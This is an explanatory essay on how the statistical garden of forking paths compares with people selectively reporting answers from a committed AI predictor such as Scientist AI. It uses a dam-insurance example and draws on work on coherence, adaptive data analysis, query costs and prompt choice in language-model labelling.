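# The garden of forking paths and queries to AI predictors: where the analogy breaks down

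## AI predictors, commitment and the garden of forking paths

The garden of forking paths is a statistical problem in which researchers let their data guide their choice of analysis and so overstate the strength of their result, even though they run only one analysis. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, and Eric Loken named the problem in their 2013 paper *The garden of forking paths*, after a short story by Jorge Luis Borges.

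An AI predictor is a system that takes a question and some context and returns a probability or other estimate, without acting on the world itself. Someone who consults one can phrase a question in many ways and pass on whichever answer suits them, which resembles a scientist choosing among analyses. They can do this even after a commitment, in which the predictor's makers publicly fix it before anyone uses it so that nobody can alter it to suit an answer. Scientists have developed remedies for their version of the problem, and whether those remedies would work for AI predictors depends on how closely the two cases match.

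### One test, many possible tests

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, were true. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a test for an effect that does not exist will give a significant result about one time in twenty.

A p-value is the probability of getting data like those observed if chance alone is at work. It therefore involves data sets that the researchers never saw, and the whole argument about forking paths depends on this. The definition is easy to get backwards. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the version of Gelman and Loken's argument published in American Scientist, opens by describing the p-value as the probability that a result comes from random variation. Gelman disowned that sentence in a blog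 post, *didnt say part 2* (2014), and attributed it to the magazine's editing.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study of 100 internet volunteers and 24 college students. The psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women in the most fertile days of their menstrual cycle were three times as likely as other women to be wearing a red or pink shirt. When Gelman objected that they could have reported many other comparisons, Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this, but argue that the hypothesis left most of the analysis open.

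Beall and Tracy found their pattern after combining red and pink, but a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. The choice of cycle days gave them more flexibility. They counted days 6 to 14 as peak fertility and called this standard practice in their field, while a US government health site gives days 10 to 17. Another paper in the same journal in the same year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. If an excess of red shirts in the first days of the cycle had spoiled the pattern, Beall and Tracy could have dropped those days too and truthfully said they were following the literature. They could also have pooled their two samples, or reported a difference between students and older women. Nine of the 24 students stayed in the sample even though they failed the study's own written criterion on days since menstruation.

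Suppose shirt colour has nothing to do with fertility. A researcher tabulates the shirts, notices which grouping of colours shows the largest gap, and tests only that grouping. She runs one test, but its p-value is correct only if she would have tested the same grouping whatever the data looked like. If pink had stood out, she would have tested pink. Her false alarm rate is therefore the chance that at least one of the groupings would have been statistically significant. For three unrelated comparisons at the 5 per cent level, that chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Three colour groupings, two choices of comparison days and three ways of handling the samples make 18 possible analyses, and 18 unrelated tests would produce at least one false alarm about 60 per cent of the time. The real analyses overlap because the same women appear in many of them, so the true figure would be lower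 than 60 per cent, though still above 5.

This arithmetic is an illustration. Gelman and Loken do not calculate an error rate for the study, but they guess that a repeat under a preset protocol would reach significance about 5 per cent of the time, the rate expected if there were no effect. The error rate rises because the choice of test depends on the apparent signal in the data. If a researcher picked the colour grouping by tossing a coin, her error rate would stay at 5 per cent.

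Gelman and Loken concede that it is somewhat paradoxical to criticize researchers for tests they never ran. But they answer that anyone who relies on a p-value has already made a claim about what would have happened with other data, and has to accept questions about it. A researcher might insist that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, partly because a researcher with a fixed plan could have registered it. Or the researcher might admit that other data would have led to a different paper, and say that a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, but a researcher who gives it can no longer claim that chance alone would produce so extreme a result less than 5 per cent of the time.

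The shirt hypothesis could still be true. The choice of analysis matters little when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise, because most reasonable analyses will agree. But the psychology studies in question had small samples and noisy measures.

### Fishing, file drawers and preregistration

Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons. In the textbook case, the researcher chooses φ before seeing y. Under forking paths, the researcher computes T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. P-hacking, or fishing, means computing the test for several values of φ and reporting the best result.

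P-hacking and forking paths can inflate the error rate by the same amount, but they feel different to the researcher. A p-hacker has discarded other results, while a researcher on a forking path has run only one analysis and saw only one sensible choice at each step. Gelman and Loken came to regret the word "fishing" because researchers who knew they had run only one analysis heard it as an accusation of cheating, knew the accusation was false, and concluded that their p-values were sound.

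The file drawer problem concerns whole studies. Suppose twenty teams test the same non-existent effect, each with a single analysis chosen in advance. On average, one team will get a significant result by chance. If that team publishes and the other nineteen leave their null results unpublished, readers will see only the one significant study. The published record will be misleading even though every team analyzed its data properly.

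Preregistration means defining the entire protocol for collecting and analysing the data ahead of time, normally in a public, dated document. It deals directly with forking paths, because φ can no longer depend on y. It is less effective against p-hacking. The researcher can still run extra tests, but readers can compare the paper with the plan to see which test the researcher had promised. Preregistration does little by itself about the file drawer. A public register may show that a study began, but somebody has to notice that the results never appeared, and Gelman and Loken warn that the file drawer would remain a problem even for preregistered replications.

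The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl showed how a fixed analysis plan can test a finding. As American Scientist recounts, they found a large and statistically significant relationship between political extremism and seeing images as black or white rather than in shades of grey. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and a predetermined analysis. Based on the first estimate, the repeat had a 99 per cent chance of reaching significance, but the result was p = 0.59.

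Gelman and Loken do not present preregistration as a general solution. They say that their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data, and that registering a plan is close to meaningless for public data that researchers already know well. An AI predictor raises the same problem if people can consult it before they register anything, and consulting it may take only seconds.

### The Scientist AI predictor

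The clearest proposal for an AI predictor in this sense is Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals in the world. Scientist AI would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, and would have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account.

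The formal version uses statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A query is a pair (x, y), where y is the statement and x is the context taken as given. (This y is unrelated to the y that stands for data in Gelman and Loken's notation.) The predictor returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1.

That number estimates a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating prior beliefs on evidence. The prior, P₀, assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world and would typically favour simpler ones. The evidence is a fixed data set of n observations, Dₙ. Updating the prior on this data gives the posterior Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), and the correct answer to the query is Pₙ(y | x), the probability of y given both the context x and the data. Computing this exactly is infeasible, so developers would train a neural network to approximate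 it, using a training objective that is minimised only when every answer equals the posterior. The network can answer directly or average over a sample of possible explanations.

Most of the data would be things people have said or written, which the design does not assume are true. If an engineer writes in a letter that a bridge is safe, the data set records that the engineer wrote this and when. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the bridge being safe. This is meant to keep the system from repeating what people say or telling them what they would like to hear.

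Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that each query must have only one valid answer. If several answers were equally correct, the system could choose among them to serve a hidden goal, for example by giving the forecast that would bring itself about. For similar reasons, they wanted the system to keep no memory between queries. Each query goes to a "fresh instance", and identical queries get the same result. The predictor as defined in 2026 is also stateless, so its output depends only on the current query. This is meant to prevent a would-be agent from pursuing a plan across queries. A side effect is that the predictor treats a person's fortieth attempt at a question exactly as it would treat a first attempt.

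Scientist AI is still a proposal in important respects. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of ample data and computing power. Ordinary language models can also serve as AI predictors, though their developers did not train them towards a posterior of this kind.

### What commitment fixes and what it leaves free

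A predictor of this design is well suited to commitment. Once its makers choose the prior, the class of models and the data, the correct answer to every query is fixed. Publishing the trained weights also fixes the approximation that users will receive. The commitment has to name a version of the predictor, because a larger data set produces a new posterior and therefore a new predictor. If answers come from averaging over sampled explanations, the commitment also has to cover the sampling settings, or two identical queries might return slightly different numbers.

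Committing to an AI predictor fixes the number it returns for each query, so nobody can retrain it because an answer was unwelcome. But people can still choose which queries to try and which outputs to show to others.

Suppose the owner of an ageing dam wants to persuade an insurer that the structure is sound, and both of them trust a committed predictor. The owner asks how likely the dam is to need an "emergency repair" within five years. She tries forty wordings of the question, replacing that phrase with "urgent unplanned repair", "repair that cannot wait for scheduled maintenance" and so on. Most of the answers are near 12 per cent. She sends the insurer only the lowest, 7 per cent, with the exact query that produced it. The insurer puts the same query to the same predictor and also gets 7 per cent. Her report is accurate but leaves out the other thirty-nine answers.

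Some of her leeway comes from the predictor's imperfections. An ideal predictor should give the same probability to two wordings that mean the same thing, but a trained network may not. Bengio and colleagues (2026) listed paraphrase and translation among the tests that a working version should face. Current language models have this weakness. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them and measured the gap between a model's direct answer and one assembled from its own partial answers. Rewording typically shifted that gap by 0.16 to 0.64 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

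A better predictor would reduce that kind of variation, but the owner could still seek a lower probability in other ways. She could ask about repairs that "the regulator formally declares an emergency", a narrower event that cannot be more probable. She could also change the context by attaching last year's favourable inspection and leaving out an older report of seepage. The probability of a repair given only the inspection is lower than its probability given both documents, and a perfect predictor would return that lower figure. An insurer who reads the query closely may notice the narrow definition, but would find it harder to notice the missing report without knowing that it exists.

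In Gelman and Loken's terms the owner is fishing, since she looks at forty results and reports the best. A more innocent owner might ask once, get 15 per cent, decide that "emergency" was too vague, reword the question, add a document she had forgotten, and stop when the answer seems about right. She has a decent reason for each revision, as Beall and Tracy did for each of their choices. But she has still made several queries and seen the answers, whereas a researcher on a forking path may have run only one test.

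The safety argument for Scientist AI does not cover either version. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantee to dangers that arise from within the predictor. They exclude adversarial queries and misuse by people who deliberately put an honest predictor to harmful ends. They aim to show that training is unlikely to produce a system that deceives its users, so it is reasonable for them to exclude these cases, including users who deceive one another with the system's honest answers.

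Two safeguards in the design are relevant to the dam owner's case, but neither covers it. The first is a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The designers could specify a dam failure as the harm, but the guardrail checks one release at a time, and giving it a history of earlier queries is optional. The second safeguard requires the surrounding software to follow explicit, audited criteria when it selects among outputs. A program that drew forty answers and released the lowest would have to declare this, but the rule does not apply to the owner, who selects by hand after the software has returned all forty.

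## What a fork changes: chance in the data or spread across wordings

The red-shirt study and the dam owner's report can both mislead, but for different reasons. If shirt colour has nothing to do with fertility, the study's result came from chance. The owner's 7 per cent misleads because it is the lowest in a range of answers that the insurer has not seen. It did not come from that kind of chance, because the same query returns it every time.

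### Counterfactual tests and actual queries

Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, asked Gelman whether forking paths were any different from running many tests and reporting the significant ones. His example, from Gelman and Loken, was an imaginary study of how Democrats and Republicans perform on a maths test set in the context of either health care or the military. The expected pattern might appear among men only, among women only or in the whole sample, and the researcher could explain any of these results, which looked to Wiebe like ordinary multiple testing. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, replied that it was "multiple potential testing", in which the researcher may run only one test but picks it after seeing the data.

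A commenter on the post described a drug trial with three doses and patients of both sexes, which makes six groups and 15 possible pairs. After informally comparing all 15 pairs, the researchers see that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and they test only that pair.

Anyone who holds the trial's records can run the other 14 tests. But nobody can find out which pair the researchers would have tested if chance had given them different patients, and the p-value depends on that. A committed predictor has nothing that corresponds to the different patients. The alternatives to the owner's query are other queries to the same predictor, and anyone with access can make them all. Her search is therefore more like p-hacking, where the rejected results exist, than like forking paths.

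The two errors are also measured differently. A statistical test's error is the share of repeated samples in which the whole procedure would give a false alarm, while the error in the owner's report is the gap of five percentage points between the answer she sent and the answer that most wordings return. A new sample will usually expose a false alarm, as it did in the study of political extremism and shades of grey, but repeating the owner's query with the same wording doesn't reveal the gap.

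Gelman told Wiebe that he preferred to present the whole grid of relevant comparisons, rather than preregister a single comparison or apply a correction to the most extreme one. Ideally he would use a multilevel model, which estimates the comparisons together and pulls the noisier ones towards the average. The first half of this advice, presenting all the comparisons, suits a predictor well, because the owner already has her forty answers and could send them all.

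### Someone who asks only once

An owner who makes a single query has no rejected answers to hide, but she may still be on a forking path. Perhaps she has used the predictor for years and believes it gives lower probabilities when questions are written in formal engineering language. She words her question that way, gets 8 per cent and reports it.

A researcher who picked a test for the same reason, before seeing any data, would do little harm, because every valid test at the 5 per cent level has the same risk of a false alarm. Wordings, however, can differ consistently in the answers they produce. If the formal wording returns 8 per cent and the plain one 12, an owner who chooses the formal wording in advance is certain to get the lower figure. Choosing in advance prevents the forking-paths problem but does not remove this bias.

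Whether she is on a forking path depends on where her expectation came from. If she learned it from earlier queries to the same predictor, then different answers would have led her to a different wording, which is the dependence Gelman and Loken describe. Those earlier queries arguably belong in her query count even if they concerned other dams. If she relied on a general hunch about formal language, nothing the predictor returned affected her choice, and her question is slanted like a leading question in a survey. In both cases the insurer can ask the plain question and get 12 per cent.

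Another owner asks once in neutral language, gets 9 per cent and stops, but would have tried again if the answer had been 15. If two equally reasonable wordings return 9 and 15 per cent, and she picks one at random to try first, half the time she gets 9 and stops. The other half she gets 15, tries the other wording and reports 9. She always reports 9, whereas an owner who accepted the first answer would report 12 on average. When she stops after one query, she has hidden nothing, and the only fault is that she would have asked again after getting 15.

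The objection is partly right. The owner may have steered the answer even if she made only one query, and nobody can recover her intentions from the predictor. But the insurer can still make the query the owner would have made next, while a critic of the drug trial has no equivalent check.

### Why two queries give different answers

A predictor's answers can differ because of random sampling, incoherence or the information each query supplies. Only incoherence is a defect in the predictor's judgement.

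A language model's output is normally somewhat random, so the same query may return 11 per cent once and 13 the next time. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, see no reason to discard an election forecaster because a candidate's chances move from 48 to 50 per cent between runs. Averaging many answers removes this variation, though there may be little to remove. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B questions about share prices five times each, and 95 per cent of the answers were identical all five times.

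A predictor is incoherent if no single probability distribution could produce all of its answers. In the simplest case, it gives different probabilities to two equivalent wordings. Paleka and colleagues list ten conditions that a coherent forecaster must meet, including that equivalent wordings get the same probability, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that no statement is more probable than another that follows from it.

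The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets against it wins whatever happens. A combination that does is called a Dutch book, and Andrews and Sarkar use its guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. In one of their worst cases, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1, although the two halves add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who backs both halves and bets against the whole, with a third of a unit on each, gains about 0.011 units in every outcome. Someone can therefore choose the higher figure for the whole range by asking for it directly, or the lower one by asking about the halves and adding them.

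Sampling and incoherence are hard to tell apart in practice. Potash worded some test items three ways to separate unstable answers from contradictions that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, between their direct answers and the answers assembled from their parts. GLM's gap mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, with a persistent part of 0.11, while Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. The uncertainty ranges for the persistent parts overlap. Potash also ran each wording only once per model, so the scatter mixes random sampling with sensitivity to wording.

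A perfectly coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, for example one who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent. A good coherence score also covers only the events in the test, and adding events can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it. Correcting some kinds of incoherence may not reduce others. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy some of their conditions, it did no better on the rest, though they used models from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar brought incoherence close to zero by asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 of their next-day events in a single query, but a person who asks one question at a time doesn't get this benefit.

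### Different conditions, different correct answers

Two queries can also return different probabilities because they take different things as given, and then both answers may be correct. Let x be a general description of the owner's dam, y the statement that it will need an emergency repair within five years, and z the statement that it has a history of seepage. Imagine 1,000 dams that fit the description, with these records:

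| | Needed repair | Did not | Total | Share needing repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| No seepage | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| All dams | 120 | 880 | 1,000 | 12% |

The risk is 12 per cent given only the description, P(y | x), and 40 per cent given the seepage as well, P(y | x, z). A perfect predictor would return one figure or the other, depending on whether the query mentions the seepage. An owner who knows about the seepage and leaves it out can truthfully say that the predictor put the risk at 12 per cent.

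The condition can concern a source of evidence instead of the dam, or whatever else the question is about. In one of the test items that Potash used, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the rules for judging their reliability give an exact probability of 30.7 per cent that it will. One source, a newspaper, reports that the plant will stay open. The correct answer falls to 11.4 per cent if the query adds that the newspaper is careful, and rises to 37.4 per cent if it adds that the newspaper is careless.

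Coherence requires the probabilities with and without seepage, weighted by the chance of each case, to average to the original figure: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12. A fact that would lower the estimate if true must therefore raise it if false. Before looking, an honest person cannot expect the evidence to lower the probability. But someone who has already looked can choose which findings to include in the query. Ten documents allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different selections, and a perfect predictor has a correct answer for each.

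Leaving evidence out is sometimes legitimate. An engineer may want the base rate for similar dams before considering this one, or may want to know how much a single inspection changed the estimate. But it is a mistake to present such an answer as the best estimate available. Doing so violates what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, which says that a person's probability should rest on everything relevant that the person knows. The predictor cannot enforce this requirement because it has no access to what the owner left out.

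Two questions can look like rewordings of each other when they are about different conditions. Another of Potash's items describes 500 batteries, some charged slowly and some fast. Of those charged slowly, 59.8 per cent kept most of their capacity. If a technician took any of the 500 at random and charged it slowly, the probability of that result would be 52.6 per cent. It is lower because the batteries that had been charged slowly came mostly from a newer and better production line. "How likely is a slowly charged battery to last?" could refer to either figure, and a company that sells slow chargers would naturally quote the higher one. On a similar item, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the observed rate when the question was about an intervention. Before calling a predictor incoherent, one has to establish that the two wordings mean the same thing.

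The Scientist AI design targets incoherence, a defect that a better predictor could remove. Bengio and colleagues describe a neural network's direct answers as "potentially incoherent", and their training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities. If the training succeeded completely, asking about the whole five years would give the same answer as adding up the years one by one. The owner could no longer steer the answer by paraphrasing the question, but could still steer it by choosing the conditions.

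### How adaptive questions wear out a dataset

Computer scientists have a theory of repeated querying, called adaptive data analysis, but it concerns queries to a dataset rather than to an AI predictor. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the field with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), partly in response to the problem that Gelman and Loken had described. In their set-up, a program holds n records drawn at random from a population. An analyst asks for the population average of some quantity, receives an estimate and uses it to choose the next question. The program has to keep all k answers within a margin t of the true population values.

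If the analyst fixes every question in advance, the program can report averages from the sample. Each average is unlikely to be far off, and the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of k to keep all k averages accurate with high probability. This reasoning fails when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the analyst can then pick questions that fit chance patterns in the sample.

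Dwork and colleagues give a simple example. Each of n records contains d measurements, all pure noise with a true average of zero. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative, then computes a score by adding the measurements with positive averages and subtracting those with negative ones. The signs are due to chance, but choosing what to add and subtract this way makes every chance deviation raise the score's sample average. The score's true average is still zero, but its sample average is about √(2/π) × √(d/n) standard deviations, or 0.8 when there are as many measurements as records.

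The same thing happens when people reuse test data in machine learning. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which the labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 training records and a holdout of another 10,000 for checking. She used the holdout to confirm which of 10,000 variables seemed to predict the label, then built a classifier from 500 of them, which scored over 63 per cent on the same holdout.

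The remedy is to add a little random noise to each answer. With the right amount, replacing any one record hardly changes the probability of any sequence of answers, a property known as differential privacy. The answers then reveal little about the accidents of the sample, so the analyst has little to exploit. Dwork and colleagues' 2015 method, Thresholdout, also limits what each answer reveals. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the holdout data, the analyst learns only that it matches. Otherwise, she gets the holdout value with noise added. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the false accuracy disappeared.

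Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that noisy answers need a sample of order √k / t². Protecting a sample of size n over k answers takes noise of about √k / (nε), where ε measures how much the answers may reveal. The noise must stay below t, and ε must be about t for the answers to hold in the population. Setting √k / (nt) equal to t gives n = √k / t². A newer method by Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, needs only about √k / t + 1 / t², which nearly matches the known theoretical minimum. The table leaves out constants and, for the noisy methods, logarithmic factors, so its last column gives only a rough sense of scale.

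| Questions and answers | Sample size, in order of magnitude | For k = 1,000,000 and t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | log k / t² | 1,400 |
| Adaptive, plain averages | k / t² | 100,000,000 |
| Adaptive, with noise (2015) | √k / t² | 100,000 |
| Adaptive, with noise (2026) | √k / t + 1 / t² | 10,100 |

The number of times the analyst adapts can matter more than the number of questions. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) describes an analyst who submits questions in r batches and looks at the answers only between batches. For questions of this kind, Dwork and colleagues had already found a method that needs a sample of order r log k / t², which is modest when r is small.

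Randomness is essential to the strongest of these guarantees. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power needs only roughly n questions to defeat any program that doesn't use randomness, whereas programs that add noise can withstand about n². In the simplest version of the attack, the analyst lists every dataset that fits the answers so far and picks a question that will eliminate a good share of them whatever the reply. Once she has identified the sample, she asks a question whose answer in the sample is far from its answer in the population. Against analysts with realistic computing power, pseudorandom numbers generated from the sample itself can be enough.

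### Why added noise would not help with a predictor

None of these papers considers a person who picks among an AI predictor's answers, so it is only an inference that their remedy would not work in the dam owner's case and could make it worse.

When an analyst studies a population by querying a program that has only a sample, each exact answer makes the next one less trustworthy. Adding noise to the answers protects against this. A committed predictor does not have this problem, because its ten-thousandth answer is as good as its first. If its weights are published, there is also no secret for noise to protect.

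Querying Scientist AI differs from querying a sample, even though it would learn from a finite dataset, because an exact posterior already takes all of that data into account. Choosing a question in the light of earlier answers adds no evidence about the world, so the posterior remains the right answer, given the prior, however the person came to ask. A real network only approximates the posterior, and the lowest of forty answers is likely to be below the exact posterior for that question. The network's errors were there before the first query, though, and further queries do not enlarge them.

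Fresh noise would give the owner something new to select from. Suppose a perfectly coherent predictor puts the risk at 12 per cent, and its operators add random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to each answer. Without the noise, forty identical queries all return 12 per cent. With it, the lowest of the forty answers will average about 7.7 per cent, even though she never changes the wording. The operators could prevent this by computing the noise from the text of the query, so that identical queries always get identical noise. But each paraphrase would then get its own noise, and she could again choose among paraphrases to get a lower figure.

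The two problems also call for different guarantees. Methods for adaptive data analysis guarantee that every answer will be close to the truth about its own question. The owner's report can fully meet that standard even if she asks a perfect predictor about the favourable inspection and leaves out the seepage. The insurer needs to know how the answer compares with the answers to other reasonable queries, and making each answer more accurate does not provide that comparison.

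## How far cheap repeated querying can move a reported answer

The gap between the owner's reported answer and a typical one depends on how many wordings she tries and how widely their answers vary. Trying another wording takes very little effort, but the gap grows slowly with the number of tries and can never exceed the range of answers that acceptable wordings produce.

### The lowest of n answers

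Suppose the typical answer for a dam is 10 per cent. Suppose also that answers to reasonable wordings of the question are normally distributed around that figure in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of wordings would then give an answer between 6.3 and 15.5 per cent.

If the owner picks n of these wordings at random and reports the lowest answer, how far her answer falls depends on the expected maximum of n draws from a normal curve, which is 1.87 standard deviations for 20 draws. With 20 wordings, her answer falls from −2.20 in log-odds to −2.20 − 1.87 × 0.5 = −3.13, or about 4.2 per cent. A prospective buyer who wants to bargain down the price of the dam could instead report the highest of 20 answers, which would be about 22 per cent. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests of effects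 that don't exist, 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Tries | Expected extreme, in standard deviations | Owner's lowest answer | Buyer's highest answer | Chance of a false positive in as many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8% | 17% | 23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.2% | 22% | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.1% | 28% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.2% | 36% | almost 100% |

A researcher who runs 100 independent tests is almost certain to find something to report. The owner gets more than half of her total reduction from the first five queries, and going from 100 queries to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point.

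The two cases look more alike in their arithmetic. A test statistic for a non-existent effect also follows a normal curve, so the largest of 20 such statistics averages 1.87 standard deviations too. The researcher needs only one of them to pass a fixed threshold, and the 5 per cent convention makes that threshold easy to pass. The owner instead reports a number, and the insurer can see how low it is.

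An insurer's cut-off also gives the owner a threshold to meet. Suppose the insurer offers a standard premium to any dam with a predicted risk below 5 per cent. Under the same assumptions, about 7 per cent of wordings qualify, and 20 tries give her a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the cut-off is 1 per cent, fewer than one wording in a million qualifies, and even 1,000 tries give her less than one chance in a thousand.

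The other difference is that a larger sample or a more precise measurement leaves the false positive rate at 5 per cent per test, because the test rescales the noise each time, whereas a more coherent predictor reduces the owner's leeway by narrowing the spread of answers. With a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.5, 1,000 wordings would get her down only to 6.2 per cent, a smaller drop than five wordings give her in the table. A standard deviation of about 0.27 would fit the forty wordings she tried earlier, where most answers were near 12 per cent and the lowest was 7.

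Potash's figures for the effect of rewording on incoherence, 0.16 to 0.64 in log-odds, roughly indicate the plausible range for the spread of answers. With a spread of 0.64, the lowest of 100 answers would be 2.2 per cent and the highest 36 per cent. With a spread of 0.16, they would be 6.9 and 14 per cent. The spread therefore matters more than the number of queries, at least once the owner has made a few dozen.

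Real questions don't have a million reasonable wordings, although the formula would let a buyer who tried that many report 56 per cent, because a normal curve has no end. Once the buyer has tried every wording a reader would accept, they can only repeat a query, which yields nothing new if the predictor always gives the same answer, or ask something a careful reader would reject.

The table is also based on random searching, but the owner can do much better by learning as she goes. Suppose the wording involves ten independent choices, such as "repair" or "remedial work", and active or passive voice. Each choice moves the answer up or down by 0.158 in log-odds, which gives the same overall standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest answer from the 1,024 combinations is 2.2 per cent, and a random search would take about a thousand queries on average to find it. The owner can instead start from one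 wording, change one choice at a time to see which way the answer moves, and then combine the ten options that lower it, which takes 12 queries. Real wording effects will not add up so neatly, but a determined person would probably use some systematic search of this kind. The lowest answer that any wording can give then matters more than the number of queries.

### What a thousand queries cost

Language model providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, with separate rates for input (the text a user sends) and output (the text the model produces). Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6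 Luna.

Suppose each query contains 1,000 tokens, enough for the question and about a page of context. A short answer with some explanation might take 500 tokens, and an answer with long reasoning might take 5,000.

| Model | 1,000 queries, short answers | 1,000 queries, lengthy reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.80 | $6.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $7 | $52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $28 | $208 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $35 | $260 |

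Attaching a 50,000-token inspection file to each of 1,000 queries adds $400 at Claude Fable 5.2's normal input rate. If the file is the same every time and the provider reads it from a cache, the rate falls to $0.20 per million tokens and the file adds only about $10 in total.

The owner can also have a language model write the paraphrases for a similar price. If the predictor's makers have published its weights, she can run it on rented or borrowed hardware and pay no fee per query. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers for their study of incoherence, many more than she would need.

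Higher prices would do little to restrain her. If every query cost ten times as much, an owner with a fixed budget could run 100 queries instead of 1,000, and would report 3.1 per cent instead of 2.2. Twenty queries with lengthy reasoning cost about $5 even at GPT-6 Astra's rates, and are enough for her to report 4.2 per cent.

### Choosing a prompt to get a label or a ranking

The best evidence on deliberate selection comes from work on labels and scores. Social scientists now use language models to label large collections of text, such as marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then test whether the labels differ between groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. The choice of model, prompt and settings could affect the conclusion.

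One team replicated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They collected 13 million labels from 18 language models, using five to seven prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

Even when no one tried to cheat, the conclusions were often wrong. The overall error rate was about 31 per cent for the best models and about half for the smallest, giving equal weight to cases where human labels showed a difference and cases where they didn't. With GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, the labels produced a significant difference in 26 per cent of the cases where human labels showed none. They missed 32 per cent of the differences that human labels did show, and reversed the direction of another 4 per cent.

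Deliberate selection had a much larger effect. For 94.4 per cent of hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did differ, at least one combination hid the difference in 98.1 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 per cent. Some combination nearly always gave the correct conclusion too, so a researcher could usually choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

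Those figures overstate what someone could do with a committed predictor, because they allow a free choice among 18 models. When the team kept only the seven best models, the share of false differences that someone could manufacture fell to 69.7 per cent, and the share of real ones that someone could hide fell to 68.1 per cent. Someone committed to a single model could choose only among the five to seven prompts. The models are also old, and include Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, all much weaker than the models of late 2026. Error rates fell with size in every family, but the gains were shrinking. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's error rate only from 36.6 to 31.6 per cent.

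The result for the seven best models also shows that the formula for independent tests overstates the risk here. Their labels gave false positives about 27 per cent of the time on average. If each of at least 35 combinations had an independent 27 per cent chance, a researcher would find a false positive for almost every hypothesis. The actual figure was about 70 per cent because the errors clustered on the same hypotheses. Where the human labels came close to significance, a small change in the labels could change the result, and the risk of a false positive approached 70 per cent for a single combination. Other hypotheses gave no false positive with any combination the team tried. The owner's search will likewise fail, however many wordings she tries, if no acceptable one takes her answer below the insurer's cut-off.

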